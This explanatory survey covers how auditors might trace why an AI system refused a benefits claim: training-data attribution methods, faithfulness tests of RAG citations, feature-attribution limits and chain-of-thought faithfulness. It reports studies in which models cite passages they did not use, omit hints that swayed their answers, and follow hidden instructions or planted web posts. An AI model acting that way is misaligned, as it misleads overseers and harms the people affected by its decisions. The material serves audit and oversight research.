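OLMoTrace, the exact-match search tool from Liu and colleagues, uses no gradients at all. It works in five steps:

1. Find every run of tokens in the answer that also appears word for word somewhere in the training data. A run can't cross the end of a sentence, begin or end in the middle of a word, or sit inside a longer match.
2. Keep the most distinctive runs. The tool multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which favours long runs of rare words. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
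3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25 by how well they match the whole question and answer, and colour them by relevance.

The first step would be too slow if the software had to read all the training data each time, so Liu and colleagues sorted every position in the training text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The software can then find a phrase in about 40 checks, much as a person finds a name in a telephone directory, and can look up all parts of an answer at once. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

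Liu and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. They warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused the output, and they also caution against treating the documents as evidence or citations for it. A page can contain a sentence word for word in order to refute it.

Exact matching suits long answers with distinctive wording. The benefits model produces one word and a one-line reason, and for a 20-token reason the tool would keep only one matching run of text. A phrase like "Left their last job voluntarily" probably appears on a great many pages, and the tool would show ten of them at random.

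### Tests with known answers

Researchers can judge an attribution method properly only if they already know where the model learned something. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ensured this by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. In one task, each of 50 facts concerned a made-up function that always returns the same value. Between 1 and 50 documents stated each fact, in different words and formats. Yu and colleagues then asked about a fact and had each method rank all the training documents. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, recall was the share of those documents that appeared in the top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02 for any $N$, so having more documents to find doesn't in itself make the task harder.

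TRAK, a 2023 method that also compares compressed gradients, had a recall of about 0.9 when each fact appeared in one document and below 0.1 when it appeared in 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. All the other gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, stayed below 0.35 throughout. When Yu and colleagues added decoys that had the same form as the test question but were about other functions, TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero. These results are worrying because real training data contains many pages that state the same fact and many others that only look like the question.

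Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, but the standard methods average over the whole document, so the irrelevant tokens outweigh the important ones. The usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the trained model gives to a token, makes this worse because the token's gradient is proportional to $1 - p$. Once the model has learned a fact well, $p$ is close to 1, and the tokens that state the fact contribute very little.

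To remedy this, they replaced the loss with $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction but lacks the factor $1 - p$, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a setting with 50 documents per fact plus decoys, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings, the average gain ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the simplest method.

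They also checked the new loss by retraining. Using an existing set of real-world facts, they deleted the documents a method ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 8% after deletions chosen by the original TRAK, and by 40% with the new loss. For EK-FAC, the full remedy increased the fall from 30% to 46%. So the improved scores pick out documents the model depended on. But the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and in the tests with invented facts every answer was a single token. The best number of tokens to count also varied by task, and an auditor has no known answers to tune it on.

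An earlier experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe fits the same explanation. Researchers tried to make a small model less toxic by deleting the 10% of its training documents that most influenced toxic output, and toxicity fell by at most 10%. When they instead targeted clusters of influential tokens, about 2% of the text, toxicity fell four- to tenfold.

### Removing a property and retraining

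To test attribution in pre-training, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions on the same text minus every sentence with a particular property. If the second version lost an ability, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

Four of the properties were grammatical. One concerned words like "anymore", which normally need a negation ("I'm not playing anymore"). Removing the relevant sentences cut the largest model's accuracy on such words from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%. At this size, the other removals also lowered accuracy to chance or below, except for sentences like "there are few cars", which the models learned easily and the filters may not have fully removed.

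Facts were much harder to remove. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the team deleted every sentence it could find that mentioned both names, and those that mentioned only one unless that name was very common. Even so, the score of a model trained on Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3% on the facts that its data supported. It lost 261 of the roughly 660 facts it had known, but picked up some new ones. The filters will have missed some sentences, but a model can also reach a right answer from general associations or by elimination. With Warsaw gone, for example, one model correctly chose Prague as the Czech capital, which it had previously got wrong.

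The team then took only the cases in which removal had destroyed the ability. It compared each training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence with its influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, and looked at the ten sentences with the largest difference. On average, the removed sentences did score higher than the rest in most settings. The share of them in the top ten varied a lot:

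| What the model had learned | Highest share of removed sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "there are all cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words like "anymore" | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (not "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed public collection | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the final correction, did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts. A method with no curvature correction did worst throughout.

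Much of the rest was related material. For "the boy hurt himself", the top ten might include "the boy hurt his knee". For facts, 66% of the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked highest mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored well, because scaling every gradient to the same length gives very short texts an advantage. Frequent mentions of Paris may make a model more likely to answer "Paris", but a list of such mentions is of little use to an auditor who wants to know where the model learned that Paris is the capital of France.

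The models were small, and the team trained each version only once, so some of the variation may be chance. The comparison with an incorrect sentence also requires someone to know which answer is right. Removing that comparison changed the ranking little for facts, but the comparison was essential for "anymore" and "himself".

### When word matching wins and when it loses

BM25 uses neither gradients nor weights, but it beats the compute-intensive methods in several of these tests. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, it recovered the "himself" sentences perfectly because the word itself identifies them. It performed well throughout Yu and colleagues' tests because the name of an invented function appeared in the question and in the right documents but not in the decoys. In Chang and colleagues' study, it was also the best method for finding passages that state a fact.

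*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for attribution methods, removed that advantage by changing names in the training documents, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that shared wording no longer revealed the source. For a model with 8 billion parameters, BM25 then placed 31% of the right documents in its top 50, while a comparison of gradients placed 63%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which takes less computation than comparing gradients, did just as well.

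No method came first in all of the tests. One test was to find a few unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. A gradient-based method called LESS scored 0.63 out of 1 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its score dropped to 0.37 when the harmless examples included polite refusals of unsafe requests, which look similar to the unsafe examples but train a model to do the opposite. WildGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, stayed at about 0.82. An auditor looking for data that made the benefits model refuse too readily could have the same problem, because similar cases can have opposite outcomes.

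In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used even harder decoys. They wrote 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about things that don't exist and continued training nine models on them. For each article, they also wrote decoys that kept the topic, the name and much of the wording but left out or altered the facts needed to answer the questions. They asked some questions plainly and disguised others, for example with role-play or irrelevant text. Even when they picked the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and type of question, a valid source appeared in the top ten only 37.3% of the time on average. A ranking model they trained to tell real sources from decoys reached 52.2%, but only 17.7% on indirectly worded questions.

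The study used MinHash rather than BM25 to match words, and MinHash found almost nothing on the two largest models. MinHash measures how much two whole texts overlap, and a short answer overlaps very little with a full article. The result is therefore weak evidence about how BM25 would have done.

BM25 also does poorly on style. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual approach by estimating how training on the output would change the model's loss on each training passage. The researchers made one copy of the model more likely to produce the output and another less likely, then ranked passages by how differently the two copies predicted them. To compare methods, they took one training step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how far the probability of the output moved in either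 direction. On factual text, BM25 had the larger effect when they used only the top passage, but their method did when they used three or more. On literary text, their method's top 20 passages moved the probability about four and a half times as far as BM25's.

TrackStar scored barely above random passages on the factual text in this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with its success in Chang and colleagues' study. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models than Chang and colleagues did. Unlike Chang and colleagues, they also traced whole sentences that the models had written, left out TrackStar's correction for the wording of the queries, and counted passages that made the output less likely as well as those that made it more likely. They supported their ranking by retraining, but on only four sentences.

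Word matching works when the output contains a rare name or phrase that the source must also contain, and when the auditor mainly wants supporting text. It helps little with a refused benefit claim, because "resigned", "voluntary" and "benefits" are common words and the auditor is asking about a general tendency in the model that many documents may have produced together.

### What an outside auditor could run

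Few of these methods are open to someone outside the company that built the model:

| Method | Model's weights | Training data | What a result gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without some of the data | Starting weights, plus the training code and settings | Yes | A direct measure of the effect, if repeated runs agree |
| EK-FAC, TRAK | Yes | Yes | An estimate of influence |
| TrackStar | Yes | Yes, or an index that the developer has already computed | An estimate of influence |
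| OLMoTrace | No | Yes, all of it | Passages with identical wording |
| Li and colleagues' trained ranking model | Yes, in versions that use the model's internal states | Candidate documents, plus sample answers with known sources | Documents that probably support the answer |
| BM25 | No | Any collection of documents | Documents that share words with the answer |

An auditor with neither the weights nor the training data could still run BM25 on public text, such as FineWeb. A good match would show that the claim about resignations was on the web, but not that the supplier had trained on that page, let alone that the page affected the refusal. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support, not definitive proof of causation, and this would apply even if the auditor had the right documents to search.

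The auditor may do better to ask the supplier for an experiment. Retraining from scratch isn't feasible, but the caseworkers' corrections are a small dataset, so fine-tuning on them takes comparatively little compute. The supplier could take the weights from before those corrections, fine-tune once with all of them and once without those about resignations, and run the March claim through both versions. It should repeat this several times with the examples in a different order, to see whether the difference is larger than chance. This is a leave-one-out test on a whole group of documents, and it doesn't need an influence formula. If every version still recommended refusal, the resignation corrections alone probably weren't responsible, and the auditor would have to look at the other corrections, the pre-training data, or what the software sent to the model on the day.

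## Do cited sources show why a system gave its answer?

If someone saved what the software sent to the model on 10 March, an auditor can examine it far more easily than the training data. The few retrieved passages take minutes to read. Suppose the model's one-line reason also cited one of them, a paragraph on voluntary resignation. The auditor can safely treat that paragraph as the basis of the refusal only if the model used it.

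### From question to citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested a fairly typical retrieval system. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieved documents.) It worked as follows:

1. Software split a copy of Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens, put the page's title in front of each, and built an index of them.
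2. For each question, the word-matching formula BM25 picked 30 passages from the index, and a trained model re-ranked them.
3. The software gave the top five passages to a language model, along with the question.
4. The model predicted which passages were relevant and which it should cite, then wrote an answer without citations.
5. It wrote the answer again, this time with numbered markers that link phrases to passages.

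The model generates the citation markers as text, like the rest of the answer, and not from a record of which passage affected which phrase. In some other systems, the model writes its answer first and the software then searches for documents that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, because the model may not have received the cited document before it answered.

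### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. It is faithful if the source also influenced the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that receives two documents and is asked to name the capital of Germany. One document says Berlin is the capital, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both documents.

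The citation of the nightlife document is incorrect. The other citation is correct but may not be faithful, because almost any language model has learned the capital of Germany in training. The model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then cited the document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The output would look the same if the model had taken the answer from the document, so reading it can't show which happened.

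A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital. Faithfulness matters to an auditor who asks why a system refused a claim, or to a manager who wants to know what will happen when the rules change. If the benefits model applies a resignation rule from memory, it may keep applying that rule after the office has rewritten its guidance.

Like a training document, a passage can also influence a claim without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a passage and makes a false statement. A search for supporting text might find nothing, even though an auditor needs to see the misread passage.

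### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the input shouldn't change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added it to the end of another document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document 57% of the time when it had previously judged that document relevant but hadn't cited it, and 12% of the time when the document was random. The paper's headline finding, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, comes from one version of the test on one model. The researchers also didn't measure how often the citations would have changed without the added phrase.

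Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added that control. The model answered each question from five passages and ended every sentence with exactly one citation. Software then took the run of four consecutive words with the most characters from a sentence and pasted it onto the end of a passage that the answer hadn't cited. It ran the model again, with the originally cited passage still available, and checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage.

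In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which originally mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer and cited the altered summary.

The control is how often the model would cite the same passage without the four planted words. That rate is known in advance to be zero. Deleting the words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose its most probable next token, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage. The planted words therefore account for the whole effect.

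The first column of figures below gives the results of this test. The other two columns come from a variant in which the researchers planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for a different sentence. The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth draws on web pages.

| Dataset | Uncited passage: citation moved to it after planting | Passage already cited: answer cites it after planting | Passage already cited: answer cites it with nothing planted |
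|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 89.6% | 100% |

The rates of 79–90% count how often the new answer cites the passage anywhere. The researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited, so these rates alone don't measure the effect of planting. Without any planting the rate was 100%, so altering the passage lowered it. When the researchers counted only the citation on the sentence that the four words came from, that citation moved in 11–20% of cases.

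Even the rates in the first column are easy to over-read. A citation that moves shows that a few matching words can determine where the marker goes, but it doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful, since the model may well have used the article about Ledger the first time. The model also may not have used the cited passage even if the citation stays put. Khan and Bhuyan also note that the planted words are in the altered passage, so a model told to answer from the passages could be said to have followed its instructions. They didn't check by hand how often that reading fits.

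The missing control probably doesn't explain why Wallat and colleagues' 57% is so much higher, because the control figure for uncited passages should be close to zero in their test too. But they used a different model and planted the whole phrase the model had cited. They also counted only cases where the new answer repeated that phrase.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They used three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Across the four datasets, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, and in that case the agent did worse. This isn't surprising, because an agent that cites the wrong passage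 for a right answer still gets the full reward. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but not a small one. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches over several rounds. All the models had seven billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for the much larger models that companies sell.

A study of one model's internal activity suggests why matching words influence citations so strongly. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts of the model affected its tendency to cite. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared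 in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer wasn't among the most decisive factors. If this holds more widely, the benefits model might cite a paragraph on resignation mainly because the claim form and the paragraph both mention resigning.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's claim came from the passages it was given or from memory. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and ran the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had relied on the passages, and if it gave the original, it had answered from memory.

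When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered 1967. But the same model correctly answered 1037 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, even though it cited two edited passages that gave the year as 1866.

On questions about Wikipedia facts, the share of claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. It was 15.7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In the four largest models, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

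These rates depend on how far the planted date is from the true one. With dates only two to five years off, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 13.3% to 8.5%, and with dates more than a century off it rose to 17.6%. A model arguably should reject an absurd date, so the test partly measures good sense. The test is also easy to set up incorrectly. An earlier version left the original dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

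Developers often use a second model to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such checks did no better than chance at telling whether a claim came from the system's memory or from the passages. In ordinary use this result would be expected, because a true claim from memory agrees with an accurate passage. In the experiment, though, the cited passage contradicted the claim from memory and the checking models still missed the contradiction, so part of the problem may be that these models were weak.

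### Removing passages

Another way to measure a passage's influence is to remove it and see how much less likely the answer becomes. This is the leave-one-out question again, but it requires only a new run of the model, with no retraining. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of passage $c_i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X),$$

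where $X$ is the question, $Y$ is the answer the model originally gave, and $C$ is the full set of passages. A high score means that the answer became much less likely without the passage.

Removing the sentences of a long document one at a time takes many runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove random combinations of sentences and record how probable the answer is each time. They then fit a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. Each sentence's score is its weight in the formula. In one of their examples, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences.

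As with training documents, removing one passage reveals little when another contains the same information. Suppose the benefits model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 when its input includes both the paragraph on resignation and a summary page that repeats the rule. Removing either one alone lowers the probability to 0.89, and removing both lowers it to 0.30. Each passage alone scores $\log(0.90/0.89) \approx 0.01$, which suggests that neither matters, but the two together score $\log(0.90/0.30) \approx 1.10$, so the recommendation depended heavily on the rule they both contain.

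Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often a model can still answer a question about a long document, such as a company report, after the listed source is covered, because the same fact appears elsewhere. They used questions that a model had answered correctly and whose answer appeared in at least two places. They first covered the place that the benchmark listed as the source, then every copy they had found. Across four models, 41–56% of the answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered but not when all the known copies were. A test that covered only the listed source would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and included only questions with copies. In a broader sample, about one question in five had a copy of a required fact elsewhere in the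 document. Copies were most common in financial reports, which restate the same figures. Official guidance with summaries and lists of common questions probably has many too.

Removing all the copies shows whether the answer depends on the fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, can't show which copy the model used.

Removing passages is also a poor way to tell whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. Abbas and colleagues scored several methods on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and removing single passages scored only 0.54 to 0.67. They suggest that removing a passage takes away support for an answer but doesn't force the model to choose between two answers, whereas changing a date does. Removal scores require the probability of the answer, which is not available from the most advanced commercial models. Without it, an auditor would have to run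 the claim many times with and without the passage and count the refusals.

### When the source changes after the answer

All these tests require the passages as they stood when the model answered, but a citation usually preserves only a link or a number. The owner of a page can rewrite or delete it the next day. When the benefits office rebuilds its index, the software may also split the guidance in different places, so that "passage 3" now refers to different text. An auditor who follows the link in May could find that the page no longer supports a claim it supported in March, or that it now supports a claim it didn't support then, because someone corrected the page in April.

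Outsiders can put text where a system that searches the web will find it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten AI search services in Chinese and English. They found that many of the sites these services often cite let new users post with few checks. They then invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and published articles about it on such sites. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within seven days.

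The effect was much weaker on topics that other people had already written about. Once a service started citing the team's articles on the invented concept, 63% of its answers after that point cited them, compared with 19% for a topic on which people already held opinions. For an invented product, 36% of answers after that point cited the articles, but only 5% repeated their distinctive details. An article can influence an answer that doesn't repeat its details, but the gap suggests that a service can cite a page while using little of its content.

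The team also tested a commercial service, paying a marketing firm $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The firm put up 13 posts on five public sites. Within an hour, one search service cited a post and repeated details that hadn't appeared in any answer before the purchase. This shows how little money and time an attempt can take, but a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

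Unlike the poisoned training documents described earlier, planted web pages can affect an answer without any retraining, and whoever planted them can delete them afterwards. If someone saved the text, removal tests can help find the passage responsible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to hijack a model's answer, and their method ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A planted article that simply makes a false claim would be harder to catch, because the score measures how much a passage influenced the answer, not whether it is true. The benefits office searches only its own guidance, which outsiders presumably can't edit, but it would face this risk if the supplier added web search.

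### What a dated snapshot preserves

A dated snapshot is a copy of a collection from a particular time. Wallat and colleagues searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so other researchers can search the same text even though the live pages have changed. The benefits office could save a copy of its guidance every night when it rebuilds the index. That would be better than copying the live pages at another time, because the search uses the text in the index.

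Saving only the passages the software sent to the model takes less space than saving the whole collection, and it shows exactly which guidance the model received. But it can't show what the search missed. With a snapshot of the whole collection, an auditor can look for a relevant exception that never reached the model. Nobody can save the entire open web, so for a system that searches it, the retrieved pages may be all that anyone can keep.

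With either kind of copy, an auditor can later test which passages influenced the answer. A model that always picks the most probable token repeats its answer when given exactly the same input, as Khan and Bhuyan's control illustrates. The auditor can therefore reproduce the original answer and then change one thing at a time. This requires the original model, instructions and settings as well as the passages.

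### Testing the citation in the refused claim

Suppose the auditor has the March model, everything the software sent to it on 10 March, and that night's snapshot of the guidance. The cited paragraph says that people who leave a job voluntarily can't claim benefits for a period. It supports the rule but not the statement that this claimant left voluntarily, which had to come from the claim form. The form says that the claimant resigned to care for a sick relative.

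The auditor then searches the snapshot and finds a page that says carers are exempt. The search on 10 March hadn't returned that page. The citation could therefore be correct and faithful, and the refusal would still be wrong.

To find out how much the passages mattered, the auditor first runs the claim unchanged to confirm that the model still recommends refusal. Further runs could then change the input as follows:

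| Change to the March input | If the model still recommends refusal | If it now recommends payment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited paragraph | Other passages, the instructions or the model's training may supply the same rule | The recommendation depended on this paragraph |
| Remove every passage that states the rule | The model doesn't need the rule in the passages to refuse | The recommendation depended on the rule, though perhaps not on the cited copy |
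| Rewrite the rule in every passage so that resigning has no effect | The model may be relying on its training or instructions, or rejecting the edit as implausible | The model follows the rule in the passages |
| Add the page on carers | A better search alone wouldn't have prevented the refusal | The failed search probably led to the refusal |

If the model picks its words partly at random, the auditor should repeat each run, because a single changed answer could be chance. If the supplier has deleted the March model, the auditor can still compare the saved passages with the snapshot and find the missing page, but running the tests on the May model would only show how that model uses the guidance.

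## What can an explanation given afterwards establish?

Rerunning the March claim with different guidance shows an auditor how the model uses the guidance passages, but the claimant probably wants to know why the system recommended refusal. One kind of explanation scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the recommendation. Another is the model's own account of its reasoning, which people rely on afterwards even though the model may write it before its answer. Researchers can also look inside the model and try to trace the computation.

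### Scoring the inputs

Feature attribution gives a score to each feature, meaning each separate item of input, such as an applicant's income or postcode. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the score of feature $i$ as

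$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, and the sum covers every order $R$ of revealing them. $S_R$ contains the features that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The score is the average change in expected output from learning feature $i$.

The formula doesn't specify how to calculate $v(S)$. A model needs all its inputs, so the software has to fill in the ones that are supposed to be unknown, and there are two accepted ways to do this. The interventional calculation takes the missing values from applicants chosen at random, while the observational calculation takes them only from applicants who match on the known features.

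Suppose a lender's model uses only income and refuses everyone whose income is low. Half of all applicants have a low income. They all live in one postcode, and everyone else lives in another. The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, so it averages 0.5. For an applicant with a low income, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and that difference has to be divided between income and postcode.

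| | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only income known | 1 | 1 |
| Only postcode known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for income** | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = **0.5** | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = **0.25** |
| **Score for postcode** | (0 + 0) / 2 = **0** | (0.5 + 0) / 2 = **0.25** |

Both columns are correct applications of the formula, but they differ on whether postcode mattered. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) attributes the difference to correlation between features, since learning one feature in the observational calculation also gives information about every feature correlated with it.

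*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a very similar example and calls the observational scores misleading, because changing the second feature alone never changes the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes an opposing view that crediting a proxy can be useful, since it could help expose redlining, the practice of denying services to people in certain neighbourhoods, often because of race.

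Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the question. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional scores than by observational ones. Interventional scores are therefore the better guide for a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. Someone who suspects indirect discrimination may prefer observational scores, but these can't show which of two matching features a model uses. Both features would also score 0.25 if the model used only postcode.

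The interventional calculation runs the model on applicants who don't exist, such as someone with a low income in the other postcode, and nobody knows whether its predictions for them mean anything. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that relies on postcode for realistic applications and ignores it for unrealistic ones. The scores could then hide most of that reliance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that manipulation can produce almost any pattern of scores with negligible changes to the predictions. Explanations also conflict when developers are honest. The survey cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

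### Why a score of zero proves little

Even a correctly calculated score may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question, such as whether the model would have decided differently if the claimant's income had been slightly higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP, the standard method based on Shapley values, has both properties.

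If a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the person's output minus the average output, so the score doesn't show how a small change in the input would affect the output. For example, two models that use only income could each put an applicant's risk of default at 0.5. The first gives the same answer for any income near the applicant's, but its average over all applicants is 0.3, so income scores 0.2. The second model's answer changes steeply with every extra pound, but its average is 0.5, so income scores 0. Someone who read these scores as a measure of sensitivity would wrongly conclude that only the first model responds to small changes in the applicant's income.

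Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this can happen with any number of features. If the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, then for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model has both. Suppose a test uses the score to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, and has a guaranteed chance $a$ of recognising a sensitive model and $b$ of recognising an insensitive one. By their theorem, $a + b \le 1$, so the test's guarantee is no better than a coin flip's.

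This is a worst-case result. For linear models, for instance, most methods give the right answer. The researchers therefore also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, including credit approvals and images, and tested whether the scores could be used to predict which way to move a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP was almost always close to random guessing. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

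Their alternative is to change the input and rerun the model many times. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the features change by 5%, with no false alarms. This guarantee assumes the model's output can't change too abruptly. Answering a narrow question, such as whether the benefits model would still have recommended refusal after a redundancy, takes far fewer runs.

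Retraining can also change an explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) compared models of the same kind trained on the same data from different random starting points. If two features are strongly correlated and about equally useful, some versions rely more on one and some on the other, so their ranking can flip. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, where income correlated at 0.9 with the ratio of debt to income, 28% of the stated reasons for refusal changed between versions. It is less clear how different two features must be for the ranking to settle, because one of the paper's tables gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives 0% for what look like the same settings.

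Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting features with close scores as tied. This would give a lender a more stable account of what drives its decisions in general. But a refused applicant was assessed by only one of those models, and the average could hide what that model relied on.

### The model's own account

The benefits model's one-line reason is much easier to read than a table of scores. Before answering, many newer models also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that can run to several pages. The model generates this reasoning as text, and it may omit influences on the answer even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision.

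Researchers usually test for missing influences with hints:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different option. The hint might be a remark by the user or an answer key hidden in the data attached to the question.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint's influence in the written reasoning.

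Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had followed only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation discloses what influenced the answer.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions, and the models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

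The difference between the reasoning and the final answer may be the most relevant result for the benefits office. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may simply omit it, along with most of their reasoning, because answers are short. In either case, a caseworker who sees only a one-line answer misses most of the acknowledgements. An auditor may not see the full reasoning either, since several leading companies show customers only a summary.

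A larger test, from August 2026, is closer to how an office would use a model. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions of judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The input also contained clues to the user's views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, such as emails or browsing history. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it.

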